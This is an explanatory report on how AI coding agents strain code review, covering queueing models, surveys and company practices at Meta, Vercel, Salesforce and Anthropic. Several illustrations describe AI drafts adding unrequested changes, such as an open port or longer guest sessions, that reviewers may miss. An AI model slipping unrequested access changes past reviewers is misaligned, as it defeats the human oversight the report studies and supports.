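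### Is this company typical?

He and colleagues chose a company where AI had unusually good conditions, with no limits on spending and plenty of new code. The gain was much smaller in the company's older repositories. Most companies should expect a smaller rise in output, and perhaps less strain on review.

*Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes what happened at Assembled, a software company Wang co-founded, after its engineers adopted coding agents. The median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16. Assembled then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes, and merged pull requests rose to 2.4 times their level before the agents.

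Merges of large changes rose even more, to 3.5 times their earlier number, although the automated reviewer generally did not approve them. Perhaps reviewers had more time for large changes because they no longer had to read the small ones, which would be the intended result of such a system. They may also have started to approve large changes more quickly, and throughput alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

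Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a bigger step. Vercel, which hosts websites, used to require human approval for every change to a repository that includes its sign-up pages and customer dashboards. An AI agent now reviews and merges 58% of the more than 400 pull requests there each week without a human reviewer. The average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. Both companies are describing their own systems, and merge time doesn't measure how many faults got through.

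Evidence from public software projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects had no recorded review, and only about 16% had any visible human involvement, though maintainers may have read some of the others without leaving a record. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests got less review than people's, but that the gap was narrowing. Review of people's pull requests held steady over the same period, so a fall in human review is not inevitable.

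In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. This could mean less careful reading, or just wordier code. They point out that the volume of AI output may overwhelm reviewers long before any of it becomes too hard for an expert to understand.

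### Why waits grow before reviewers run out of time

Review capacity is the amount of work that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Delays become serious well before the workload exceeds this capacity.

Suppose a team receives an average of a changes per day and can review an average of m per day. The simplest queueing model treats the team as one reviewer who takes changes in order, with random gaps between arrivals and random review times. T is the average time in days from submission to the end of review, and N is the average number of changes in the queue, including the one under review.

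A new change has to wait for the N changes ahead of it and then for its own review. Each takes 1/m of a day on average, so T = (N + 1)/m. Also, if a changes arrive every day and each stays for T days, then N = aT. Putting aT in place of N gives T = (aT + 1)/m, and solving for T gives

**T = 1/(m − a)**

The figures below are an illustration, for a team that can review ten changes a day.

| Changes received per day | Average time to finish a review | Average number in the queue |
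|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 8 changes a day to 9.5 adds only 19% to the work, but each change then takes four times as long to get through review because changes arrive unevenly. At eight a day, the team has enough spare time to clear a busy morning's work by the evening. At 9.5 it has almost none, and it can't use a quiet hour on Tuesday to review changes that arrive on Thursday.

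The effect of doubling output therefore depends on how busy the reviewers were before. If this team went from four changes a day to eight, the average time would rise from about a sixth of a day to half a day, which people might barely notice. If the team went from six to twelve, it would fall behind by two changes every day and have about 40 unreviewed after four working weeks.

Real reviews differ from the model in many ways. For example, a team has several reviewers, and they can put an urgent change first. These differences make the exact times less useful than the shape of the curve, which is also steep near full capacity in more realistic models.

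Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add that faults missed in review come back as more work. In their main example, a task takes about an hour by hand. With an AI draft, the check takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts later need a repair that averages about two hours and 20 minutes. Including repairs, a task takes 51 minutes on average, so AI still saves time.

Suppose one task arrives every two hours on average. By their formula, the average wait before work starts on a task is 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it, because one long repair delays every task behind it. If the team is much busier, with nine tasks arriving every ten hours, AI cuts the average wait from about five hours to three. These numbers are illustrative too, but they show why a company should record repair time as well as review time. A fast draft helps an overloaded team only if checking and repairing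 it takes less time, on average, than doing the job by hand.

### What reviewers do when the queue is full

No queue at a real company grows forever, because people can read faster, skip some changes or find more reviewers. The company that doubled its output found more reviewers, but it relied mostly on AI review, and people skipped a larger share of the changes. It did not review each change any faster.

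Skipping can be quite rational. Bartolucci and Vivo imagine a reviewer who glances at each draft and estimates the chance p that it contains a fault. Let K be the cost of a fault that escapes, and κ the rate at which an hour of review reduces the remaining risk. The first moments of checking then save κ × K × p per hour. Let θ be the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. Checking is worthwhile only if κ × K × p is greater than θ, so the reviewer should skip any draft for which

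**p < θ/(κK)**

As the queue gets longer, θ rises, and the reviewer starts skipping riskier drafts. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, where κ and K are both 2, θ is initially 0.426 and the reviewer skips drafts with less than about an 11% chance of a fault. Making risky drafts more common adds to the congestion and raises θ to 1.316. The reviewer then skips every draft with less than a 33% chance of a fault, so careful reading declines as more drafts need it.

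This is a model of a sensible reviewer rather than an observation of real ones, but it could explain silent approvals without assuming anyone is lazy. If it is right, telling reviewers to be more careful will do little good while the queue stays full. The company would have to require human review for fewer changes or give people more time to review.

### Sorting 40 changes by risk

A company can decide in advance which changes to skip in review, instead of leaving that choice to tired reviewers. In an invented example, a team has 12 hours a day for review and receives 40 changes a day. At 30 minutes each, these would take 20 hours, so the team sorts them into risk tiers.

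| Risk tier | Changes | Changes a person reviews | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 8 | 8 | 45 | 6 |
| **Medium** | 12 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| **Low** | 20 | a sample of 2 | 30 | 1 |
| **Total** | 40 | 22 | | 11 |

The plan fits into 12 hours, and the riskiest changes get more time than before. Automated checks would still cover all 40 changes, but 18 would go live each day without human review.

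Each of the two sampled changes gets more review time than a medium-risk one because the reviewer is testing whether the low tier is as safe as the team thinks. Two a day makes 40 in four working weeks. If 5% of low-risk changes were faulty, and the reviewer recognised every fault, the reviewer would have an 87% chance of finding at least one in the sample. If 1% were faulty, the chance would be only 33%, so a month without finding a fault is weak evidence that the tier is safe.

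The plan also leaves little slack. At an average of 30 minutes each, the 22 reviews take 11 hours, and the team has 12, enough for 24 reviews. By the formula for the simple queue, the average time for a change to wait and be reviewed is 1/(24 − 22), or half a day. Two more high-risk changes would need an extra hour and a half, but the team has only one hour left. If the company's output doubled again, the high-risk changes alone would take all 12 hours.

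The hours may not be evenly shared, either. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) reports that the busiest fifth of reviewers do about 80% of the reviews. If this team had ten reviewers and followed that pattern, two of them would spend nearly four and a half hours a day on reviews, and the other eight about 17 minutes each. The team would run out of capacity when those two did, even if the average workload looked manageable. A method from the same paper for suggesting reviewers, which takes workload into account, reduced the top fifth's share to 68% without a loss of expertise.

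### Who decides what is low-risk?

The calculation depends on putting changes in the right tier. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this. In a year, the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51%, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

Meta uses a machine-learning model to score each change by how likely it is to cause a serious incident. Adams and colleagues say, for example, that flagging 10% of changes can catch 60% of those that would cause one. If ten out of 1,000 changes would cause a serious incident, the 100 flagged changes would include six of them. Reviewing those 100 is a much better use of a reviewer's time than reviewing 100 chosen at random, but the other 900 would still include four that would cause an incident.

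The score is therefore only one of several conditions for skipping human review. A change must also pass fixed rules and an AI review. The rules exclude some code altogether, such as code covered by the US law on financial reporting. When an AI agent repeatedly makes the same type of change, Meta checks that type's record for the past 60 days, and a single incident disqualifies it. Changes from AI agents also wait for a set time before they go live, so that a person can still reject them.

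By the spring of 2026 the system had put more than 331,000 changes live. Developers later reverted these changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and the changes caused serious incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Meta had chosen them because they looked safe, so both rates should have been lower even if the automated review had caught nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random, and that people may repair some harm without recording an incident. Meta could learn more by sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

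A smaller company without such a model would be safer sorting changes to network settings by what they affect, as experienced firewall teams already do, than by their length or complexity. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, found that the number of lines added or deleted was an unreliable guide to risk and that code complexity was a considerably better one. For network settings, even complexity may be a poor guide, since five extra characters can make a customer's route filter wrong.

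### How faults get through

Suppose 5% of a company's changes are faulty. In a month with 100 changes, five are faulty. If reviewers catch 60% of those, they stop three and miss two.

The company then doubles its output. There are 200 changes, and ten have a fault. The reviewers are busier and catch only 40%, so they stop four, and six get through. Output has doubled, but three times as many faults reach the live systems. These figures are also invented as an illustration, and the general formula is

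**faults that get through = changes × share that are faulty × (1 − share of faults caught)**

If reviewers had still caught 60% of the faults, four would have got through, so two of the four extra faults come from the higher volume and the other two from less careful review. To keep the number at two, reviewers would have to catch 80%, which is unlikely with twice as much to read. The number would also stay at two if reviewers still caught 60% and the share of faulty changes fell to 2.5%. Better AI drafts or better automated checks might achieve that, which may be partly why the company He and colleagues studied saw no rise in its revert rate.

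*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) offers some evidence, from before AI drafts were common, that busy reviewers catch less. The researchers compared 516 reviews of Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops, in which people caught a security fault with 374 in which they missed one. People who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss the fault. The researchers suggest that these reviewers may be tired or have less time for each review. Reviewers caught more in longer reviews and in files they had often reviewed before.

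Given that last result, a company with a growing number of changes to review may be better off giving each reviewer a few systems to know well than sending every change to whoever has done the most reviews.

Whether reviewers caught a fault also depended on its type. They caught every use of a function known to be dangerous, because it is visible in a single line, but missed 58 of the 66 access-control faults (88%). The researchers deliberately collected missed faults, so 88% is not the normal miss rate, but the difference between the two types is large. Firewall rules and sign-in policies also control access, and a reviewer usually has to know the rest of the system to see that a permission is too wide.

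A company can't calculate its own version of the formula from its review records, because they show only the faults that people caught. It could estimate how many were missed by planting harmless faults in a few drafts, and repeat the test whenever output rises. It should also report the number of faults that get through, not just their share of changes. In the illustration, the share rises from 2% to 3%, which is easy to dismiss as noise, but the engineers who run the live systems have six faults to find instead of two.

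## What reviewers say helps: a large software company and open-source projects

A company's records can show that people reviewed a smaller share of changes as output rose, but researchers have to ask the reviewers what made reviewing hard and what would have helped. Newman and colleagues asked reviewers at one large company in the summer of 2026. Other researchers have studied open-source projects, where anyone may propose a change and a small group of maintainers decides what to accept.

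### Who answered the survey

Newman and colleagues began with 24 interviews, mostly with developers who had recently commented on the most pull requests. They based a survey on the themes from these interviews and emailed it to 28,130 people chosen at random from recent commenters. About 9% gave usable answers, and 6% finished it. The researchers don't name the company but describe it as their own. Three of the four work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and Newman was an intern there.

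With a response rate of 9%, the survey's results could be far off. Of the 322 people who were asked one question, 71% agreed with it. Chance alone could move that figure by about five points either way, but if nobody who ignored the email would have agreed, the true share would be about 7%. That is very unlikely, though people who are fed up with reviewing may well be more willing to answer a survey about it.

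Comparisons between answers are safer to rely on than single percentages. Respondents said that descriptions of changes had improved but that authors had become worse at explaining them, so they weren't just complaining about everything. The survey is weakest on whether reviews catch more faults, because the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied were usually confident even when they had missed the fault.

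### From checking lines to judging intent

Seventy-one percent agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Fifty-six percent said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

Interviewees had two reasons for shifting their attention from individual lines to the big picture. Some trusted AI tools to fix small faults, which left them free to think about the design. Others had too much to review and could no longer read every line. A manager who hears that the team now "focuses on the big picture" should find out which reason applies.

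Authors also seem to discuss designs with reviewers later. Of those surveyed, 44% said authors discuss a design with them less before submitting the code, and 20% disagreed. An AI system can produce a working version so quickly that some authors build first and discuss afterwards. A reviewer who objects to the design then has to reject finished code, which is probably harder than rejecting an idea.

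This shift is risky for security settings because one wrong detail can defeat the intent. In the finance department example, the firewall rule admitted 65,536 addresses instead of 256. People can safely concentrate on intent only if software checks such details first.

### Where the extra work comes from

Newman and colleagues asked developers who had worked before AI-assisted coding how often they now ran into various problems.

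| Problem | More often than before | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| **A change was too large or touched too many files** | 60% | 13% |
| **My review was less thorough than I wanted** | 47% | 19% |
| **I felt pressure to review faster** | 42% | 13% |
| **I spent extra time on a poorly explained change** | 42% | 25% |
| **The same mistakes appeared in many changes** | 24% | 32% |
| **The author's response did not address my comments** | 24% | 31% |

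Some of the pressure came from targets. One interviewee mentioned a need to merge three pull requests a week, and another said that managers' expectations did not allow for time spent reviewing. Some reviewers were instructing an AI system through the code's author. They would write a comment, the author would pass it to the coding agent, and the reviewer would get back another wrong version.

The last two rows of the table contradict the interviews, in which people complained that authors repeated mistakes and handled comments badly. The interviewees were mostly senior developers with heavy review loads, while the survey reached anyone who had commented on a change. These problems may therefore mainly affect the busiest reviewers, and a company-wide average would hide that.

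In the survey, 56% of reviewers also found reviewing more mentally draining than before, while 24% disagreed. Most (62%) said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, which may do harm that takes years to appear. Companies that want senior engineers to approve AI drafts will eventually need new senior engineers, and junior engineers learn partly through reviews.

### AI review did not make it easier to keep up

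Most respondents (62%) said they had found it difficult to keep up with reviews in the previous six weeks, while 18% disagreed. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI in their own reviewing. Among those who answered questions about its effects, 78% said it had made their reviews better and 68% said it had made them faster.

Yet Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used or saw AI review, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI review reported slightly more difficulty. It probably didn't cause the extra difficulty, since reviewers with long queues have more reason to try it. But if AI review had solved the problem, the results should have shown some sign of that.

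Part of the explanation may be what AI reviewers comment on. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) classified 2,000 comments written by people at Meta and 2,000 written by its AI reviewer. Security accounted for 19% of the human comments and 2% of the AI ones, while best practices and coding standards accounted for 7% of the human comments and 31% of the AI ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI reviewer because the human comments had all led to changes in the code, while the AI sample included comments that developers ignored. Even so, a human reviewer who gets many AI comments about style still has to look for security faults.

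*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compares open-source maintainers before and after they began using Copilot Reviewer, an AI reviewer introduced on GitHub in February 2025. It uses the same kind of before-and-after comparison as He and colleagues. The study covers 689 maintainers who adopted the tool and 1,902 who did not, over two years, in projects written mainly in Python.

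After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each, so total comments rose by about a quarter. Submissions from human accounts jumped in the first month, then fell below the comparison group's level, while those from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these automated accounts run fixed-rule programs for jobs such as routine updates, so the study shows little about what happens when AI agents submit more code.

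The AI reviewer seemed to speed up some individual reviews. At any given moment, a change from a human account was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it, while a change from an automated account was about 21% less likely. Larger changes gained less from AI review than smaller ones.

Xu and colleagues argue that quick, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more. This is plausible, but maintainers chose when to adopt the tool. Some may have turned it on because they expected a busy month, perhaps before a new release, in which case the jump in submissions would have happened anyway. The safest conclusion is that faster individual reviews don't guarantee less work for the maintainer.

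### The remedies, ranked

Newman and colleagues also asked developers which remedies they had used or seen used, and which two had helped most. The table shows nine of the 14 remedies listed.

| Remedy | Used or seen | Named among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| **Authors review their own draft before submitting it** | 41% | 27% |
| **Reviewers get the author's intent and reasons** | 36% | 26% |
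| **The team writes down its unwritten knowledge of the code** | 40% | 19% |
| **Management encourages or rewards reviewing** | 27% | 16% |
| **A change must be ready before anyone asks for review** | 41% | 15% |
| **The system blocks changes over a certain size** | 18% | 11% |
| **The company assigns more people or hours to review** | 31% | 11% |
| **Reviewers get training or sessions to share tools** | 12% | 10% |
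| **The team holds discussions about review culture** | 22% | 3% |

The last column favours common remedies because people could choose only from those they had seen. Only 10% put training in their top two, but just 12% had seen it, so most of the people who had seen it chose it. Size limits also rank above extra people or hours when measured by the share of people who chose a remedy among those who had seen it. This measure is flawed too, because anyone who had seen only two remedies would naturally name both.

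**Authors check first.** The author reads the whole draft, runs the tests and perhaps an AI review, and fixes any problems before a colleague sees it. That way, the first person to read the draft closely is the one who knows what they asked for. Running an AI review before submission also ranked first in a separate question about AI tools.

Meta has built a tool for this kind of self-check. An AI model lists what the author wanted, based on the author's conversation with the coding agent and without seeing the code. A separate step lists what the code changes, without using the conversation. The tool then scores the mismatch between the two lists from 0 to 100. If the author asked only for a time limit on a request and the code also removes a permission check, the score should rise.

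Maddila and colleagues compared 193 pairs of successive drafts that began with a noticeable mismatch. The score fell by about 12 points on average from one draft to the next, and by nearly six points more among authors who could see it. But those authors had chosen to use the new screen, so they may already have been more careful.

Meta also lets some authors merge a change without a colleague reviewing it first. The mismatch must be low, another part of the tool must find nothing worth closer reading, and the author must confirm that the change is correct. The evidence for allowing this is much weaker. In tests on changes where human reviewers had found a real problem, the tool that looks for risky code raised no concern about roughly 42% of the changes.

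Meta attributes no defects to the self-reviewed changes, but developers later reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The difference may come from a few reverts, because only 78 authors a week were completing the self-review in late spring. Still, Meta had selected these changes because they looked sound, so their revert rate should have been lower. Self-review seems worth adding before a colleague's review. Using it as the only review abandons separation of duties, and the revert figures don't justify that.

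**Authors explain their intent.** One engineering manager asks his team to keep with each change a plan that explains the design and the reasons for it. A reviewer can compare the plan with the code and notice an addition nobody requested. The author has to write or approve the plan before the AI system drafts the code, because a plan the system writes afterwards may describe an unrequested open port as part of the design.

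**Teams write down what they know.** Experienced staff know things like which old pattern not to copy and why two services must restart in a certain order. Once this is in a file, coding agents and AI reviewers can use it, and people can stop repeating it in comments. But someone has to keep the file current, because written knowledge can go out of date, as Amazon's wiki did. One interviewee also warned that agents may treat a casual old decision as a strict rule.

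**Companies give time and credit for reviewing.** A little extra reviewing time can shorten delays considerably. In the simple queueing model, if the team that received 9.5 changes a day could review 11 a day instead of 10, the average time to finish one would fall from two days to 16 hours. Newman and colleagues also suggest making reviews visible to the team and citing them in performance evaluations, though simply counting reviews would reward quick approvals.

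**Authors submit smaller changes.** A system can block any change that touches too many files until the author splits it. This is more useful now that AI agents readily produce large drafts. At Meta, according to Adams and colleagues, the amount of code in the average human-submitted change more than doubled in a year. Each part has to make sense alone, however, and someone must still consider how the parts work together, because five changes that each look harmless can add up to a permission that nobody would have approved as a single change.

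**Reviewers choose where to look.** When Newman and colleagues asked about this separately, the most common method was concentrating on certain things within a change, which 57% said they did more than before. It ranked about level with setting aside more time and with reviewing a smaller part of the codebase. Others sorted their queue by importance or judged the risk of a change before deciding how closely to read it.

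Software can suggest where to look, but a reviewer who reads only the suggested parts may miss defects elsewhere. In Meta's tests on changes with a known defect, one of the tool's top five suggestions pointed to the defect about 10% of the time, compared with 3% for Meta's older AI reviewer. In the other 90% or so, the tool highlighted either nothing or other lines, so someone who read only the highlighted lines would have missed the defect.

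### Who pays for the review in open source

An employer can order its staff to review more, but an open-source maintainer may be a volunteer reviewing code from a stranger who never returns. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review, recruited mainly through open-source projects and also through LinkedIn. Almost half had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. Participants volunteered, so the percentages may not hold for reviewers in general.

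Since AI-authored changes became common in their projects, 78% of respondents had seen more pull requests that needed review. One respondent said it is unfair when a draft saves its author ten minutes but takes the reviewer an hour. Rahman and colleagues call the work left for the reviewer "reviewability debt". Even a correct change can create this debt if nobody explains why it is needed or agrees to maintain it.

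The researchers asked people how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For small clean-up jobs, 86% were likely to accept a human-authored change and 74% an AI-authored one. The gap was widest for refactoring (rearranging code without altering what it does), where the figures were 52% and 20%. Tests cover only some of a program's behaviour, so a reviewer has to trust the author that the rest hasn't changed.

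These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. Everyone answered the question about human authors first, and the question about AI-authored changes emphasized human explanation more. For code that affects security, the order of the questions hardly matters, because only 8% would accept even a human-authored change without asking for more.

Few reviewers wanted to reject AI-authored work outright. If they suspected that a newcomer had carelessly submitted AI output, 56% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change before reviewing it. Only 13% would close changes that looked like unedited AI output. Reviewers cared much more about how a newcomer responded to feedback than about an impressive GitHub profile. This is sensible, since an AI system can write a fluent description of code for someone who doesn't understand it.

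Such conversations may be getting rarer, or at least changing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded review on 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects. But when it compared agents' changes with people's in the same projects, 29% of the agents' changes had no recorded review, against 35% of the people's, and humans visibly took part in about 30% of each.

On human-authored changes, 94% of human comments counted as review, compared with 66% on agent-authored changes. Another 26% of the human comments on agent-authored changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failed test. Across all the changes compared, humans wrote about 0.74 review comments per human-authored change and 0.43 per agent-authored one.

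Even these figures overstate the amount of review. The researchers sorted comments with fixed text patterns and counted everything that wasn't an instruction to an agent or another automated tool as review, including "thanks" and "lgtm". They checked 800 comments by hand and found the sorting 96.5% accurate, so it is reliable, but the review category is very broad. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. A project that uses comment counts as evidence of human oversight should at least exclude instructions to agents.

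Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey proposed rules to move some of the work back to authors. In a third of the 171 usable answers, respondents asked for evidence suited to the type of change. For example, a database change might need a trial run and a plan for undoing it, while a claim that a program runs faster would need measurements. Others wanted a limit on how many AI-authored changes one person may have open, or approval from whoever is responsible for the affected area. The survey did not test whether these proposals reduce the workload or the number of faults.

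### Salesforce's review by purpose

Salesforce, which sells business software, has tried to make large changes easier to read, as its employees Appajodu and Boyapati described in *Scaling Code Reviews* in January 2026. The amount of code had grown by about 30%, and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviews took longer to complete, but the time people spent on the largest changes levelled off or fell. The company took this as a sign that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with those changes.

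Review tools usually show a change file by file. Salesforce built a system called Prizm that groups the edits by purpose instead. Prizm divides the code without splitting functions or other natural units, and sorts related edits into broad groups. It then merges groups that depend on each other, affect the same files or have a similar purpose. Prizm also looks up the original task, earlier pull requests and past defects, and flags possible security problems. The analysis can take five minutes, so it starts in the background as soon as someone opens a pull request.

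Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to make guest accounts expire after 30 days, and the draft touches 23 files. In alphabetical order, the reviewer might start with an email template and reach the expiry rule an hour later. A system like Prizm might sort the files as follows:

- the expiry rule: 6 files
- a warning email to guests: 5 files
- a new page for administrators: 10 files
- longer sign-in sessions for guests: 2 files

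Nobody asked for longer sessions. In a list of 23 files, the two that lengthen them could be far apart and look like part of the main job. If they are grouped under their own label, the reviewer is more likely to ask why they were included. The reviewer can also spend half an hour on the expiry rule and less time on the wording of the email.

An AI system assigns the labels, and it could put the session files under "expiry rule", which would make them look expected. Prizm shows its reasoning for the problems it flags, and reviewers can still read the code itself. Salesforce could measure the benefit by planting unrequested edits in some changes, then showing those changes grouped by purpose to half of the reviewers and grouped by file to the other half. It could then count how many of the planted edits each half catches.

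Appajodu and Boyapati give no such results. They report that early use by some teams showed the approach could scale, but this is the company's judgement of its own tool. According to Salesforce's *The AI Native Engineer*, every pull request requires human review, and Prizm has become one of the most widely used products inside the company. Wide use suggests that developers find Prizm convenient, but it doesn't show that they catch more problems.

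In September 2026 Salesforce reported that each developer had merged 88% more pull requests in July than a year earlier. If developers still review all of one another's changes, each has 88% more to review. To keep their total reviewing time the same, they would have to spend 47% less time on the average review. Prizm may account for some of that saving, but developers may also be reading faster and less thoroughly. In May Salesforce had listed reviewing pull requests among the jobs that AI agents now do, though people may still have been reviewing them too.

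### Remedies for configurations and compliance papers

None of these studies included people who review firewall rules or documents for audits, so whether a remedy would help them too depends on why it works.

| Remedy | Network and access settings | Compliance papers |
|---|---|---|
| **Authors check first** | Yes, by comparing the draft with the ticket and running a simulation | Yes, by opening every source and record |
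| **Authors explain their intent** | Yes, and a ticket with separate fields already does much of this | Yes, by naming the requirement that each passage answers |
| **Written-down team knowledge** | Yes, if someone keeps the lists of machines and exceptions current | Yes, if it describes what staff really do |
| **Time and credit for reviewing** | Yes | Yes |
| **Smaller changes** | Often, but settings that depend on each other must go live together | Partly, since someone must check that the sections agree |
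| **Passing tests before review** | Partly, because a wrong rule can pass | Hardly, because no test of the text shows that it is true |
| **Grouping by purpose** | Yes, when one change affects many devices | Yes, by grouping the statements that make the same claim |

Most of the remedies that depend on the draft being code let software reject a bad draft before a person reads it. An author's self-check is therefore more useful for code, where failed tests can reveal errors the author missed, than for a security policy.

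Asking for evidence suited to the type of change also applies well to network, security and compliance work. A firewall request could come with a list of the machines that would gain access, a routing change with a before-and-after simulation and a tested way to undo it, and a statement in an audit document with the dated record that supports it. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents already wanted a form of domain sign-off, with legal or product staff approving AI-written wording on sensitive subjects.

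Grouping edits by purpose would help a reviewer check the setup of a new branch office, which might need edits on 14 routers and firewalls. The reviewer could first read all the edits that let the branch reach the payroll system, then all the edits for its telephones. An edit that served neither purpose would stand out. But the grouping covers only changed lines, so the engineers in Leeds would still have needed a simulation to see the effect on the London router.

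In compliance work, the same claim often appears in several documents. A company may state in its policy, in a customer's questionnaire and in its SOC 2 description that it reviews its firewall rules every six months. Three people may each read one document and find nothing odd. If one person gets all three statements with the review records, they need to check the records only once, and they will also notice if the questionnaire lists quarterly reviews instead.

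## Anthropic and StrongDM: AI review before human approval, or in place of it

Most of those remedies assume that a colleague will read the change. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, a colleague no longer reads every change. One team at StrongDM, which builds security software, has a rule against people reviewing code.

### How much there is to read

Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's October securities filing. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic in August.

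As Anthropic warns, lines of code overstate how much useful work gets done, but anyone who reads every line has to read the useless ones too. If each engineer spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading all of it at the same speed would now take each engineer 45 hours a day.

### Does a person approve every change?

Anthropic released its AI reviewer to customers in March 2026. It wrote in the announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), that the tool would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call".

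In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, explains that Anthropic sorts its codebase into risk tiers and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". A person must approve every change to some codebases. In others, Claude can review and merge a change, and people later read only a sample of these approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones.

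Clinton's article has no date, but he puts Claude's share of merged code at about 80%, the figure for May 2026, which suggests he wrote it around then. Anthropic may have relaxed its rule after March, or the March announcement may have described only the product. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* tells customers to require a code owner's approval alongside the AI review, which is stricter than Anthropic's own practice.

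Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the share of changes that no person approves. Clinton writes that an internal agent called Claude Tag merges more than half of all code, and a member of the Claude Code team told the developer Simon Willison that it merges 65% of the product engineers' pull requests. Neither figure is that share, because an agent can also merge a change that a person has approved.

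In a talk that Anthropic wrote up as *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, described the work left to people. According to one set of notes on the talk, she listed legal review, security-sensitive code such as permissions, and questions of taste, for which her example was a snowman that Claude had drawn badly.

### How the AI reviewer works

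Anthropic runs its reviewer on nearly every pull request, in four steps:

1. **Assign agents.** When someone opens a pull request, the system starts several AI agents. A large or complex change gets more of them and a deeper reading.
2. **Search in parallel.** The agents look for bugs at the same time. Clinton writes that each has a narrow subject and can look up records of past incidents.
3. **Verify.** The system checks each suspected bug to filter out false alarms. Anthropic now requires the agents to write a proof that a finding is valid.
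4. **Rank.** The system orders the remaining findings by severity. It posts one summary on the pull request and a comment beside each faulty line.

Suppose a change lets customers download their old invoices, and one agent suspects that the page never checks whose invoice it is. Anthropic doesn't describe its proofs, but a convincing one would be a test in which customer A requests customer B's invoice and gets it. The finding should then rank well above a misspelt label. If another part of the program refuses the request, the agent should drop the finding.

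Anthropic reports that a review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. In one case, a one-line change looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer later said they would not have caught it.

The agents also find faults in old code near the change. On one open-source project, they found an existing bug that was silently wiping stored encryption keys. This is useful, but it can delay a change over problems the change didn't cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code.

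### What Anthropic's figures measure

The three best-known figures all come from Anthropic, which sells the reviewer.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **54% of pull requests get substantive comments, up from 16%** | How often review produces a comment of some weight | How many comments found real faults, and how many faults remain |
| **Engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect** | How often engineers formally object | How many wrong findings they ignored, and how many faults the agents missed |
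| **The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents** | How it does on serious faults that earlier checks missed | How it does on faults that people normally catch |

The first figure depends partly on the size of the changes. The agents found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, but in only 31% of those under 50. A company whose changes are getting longer would therefore see a larger share of them receive comments, even if the agents had not improved.

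The second figure counts only false alarms. If a month's changes contain 100 faults and the agents report 40 of them with no false alarms, engineers will mark 0% of the findings as incorrect, although the agents missed 60 faults. Engineers may also skip a wrong comment without marking it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% of developers who used AI review said they met an inaccurate or incomplete comment about half the time or more, and 54% said AI comments missed important issues that often. These developers used various tools at another company, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to read "fewer than 1%" as an error rate.

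The third figure is the most informative, because those bugs had caused real incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes running the reviewer retrospectively on changes to the company's code. A third is a substantial share of bugs that skilled engineers had missed. However, the agents can normally look up past incidents, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it withheld those records during the test. If it didn't, some of the bugs would have been easy to find.

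Even a clean test of this kind would support adding AI review more than removing people, because it covers only faults that people had missed. To know what would happen without human reviewers, Anthropic would also have to run the agents on changes in which a person had caught a serious fault. Meta ran a similar test on its tool for finding risky code, which raised no concern about roughly 42% of such changes.

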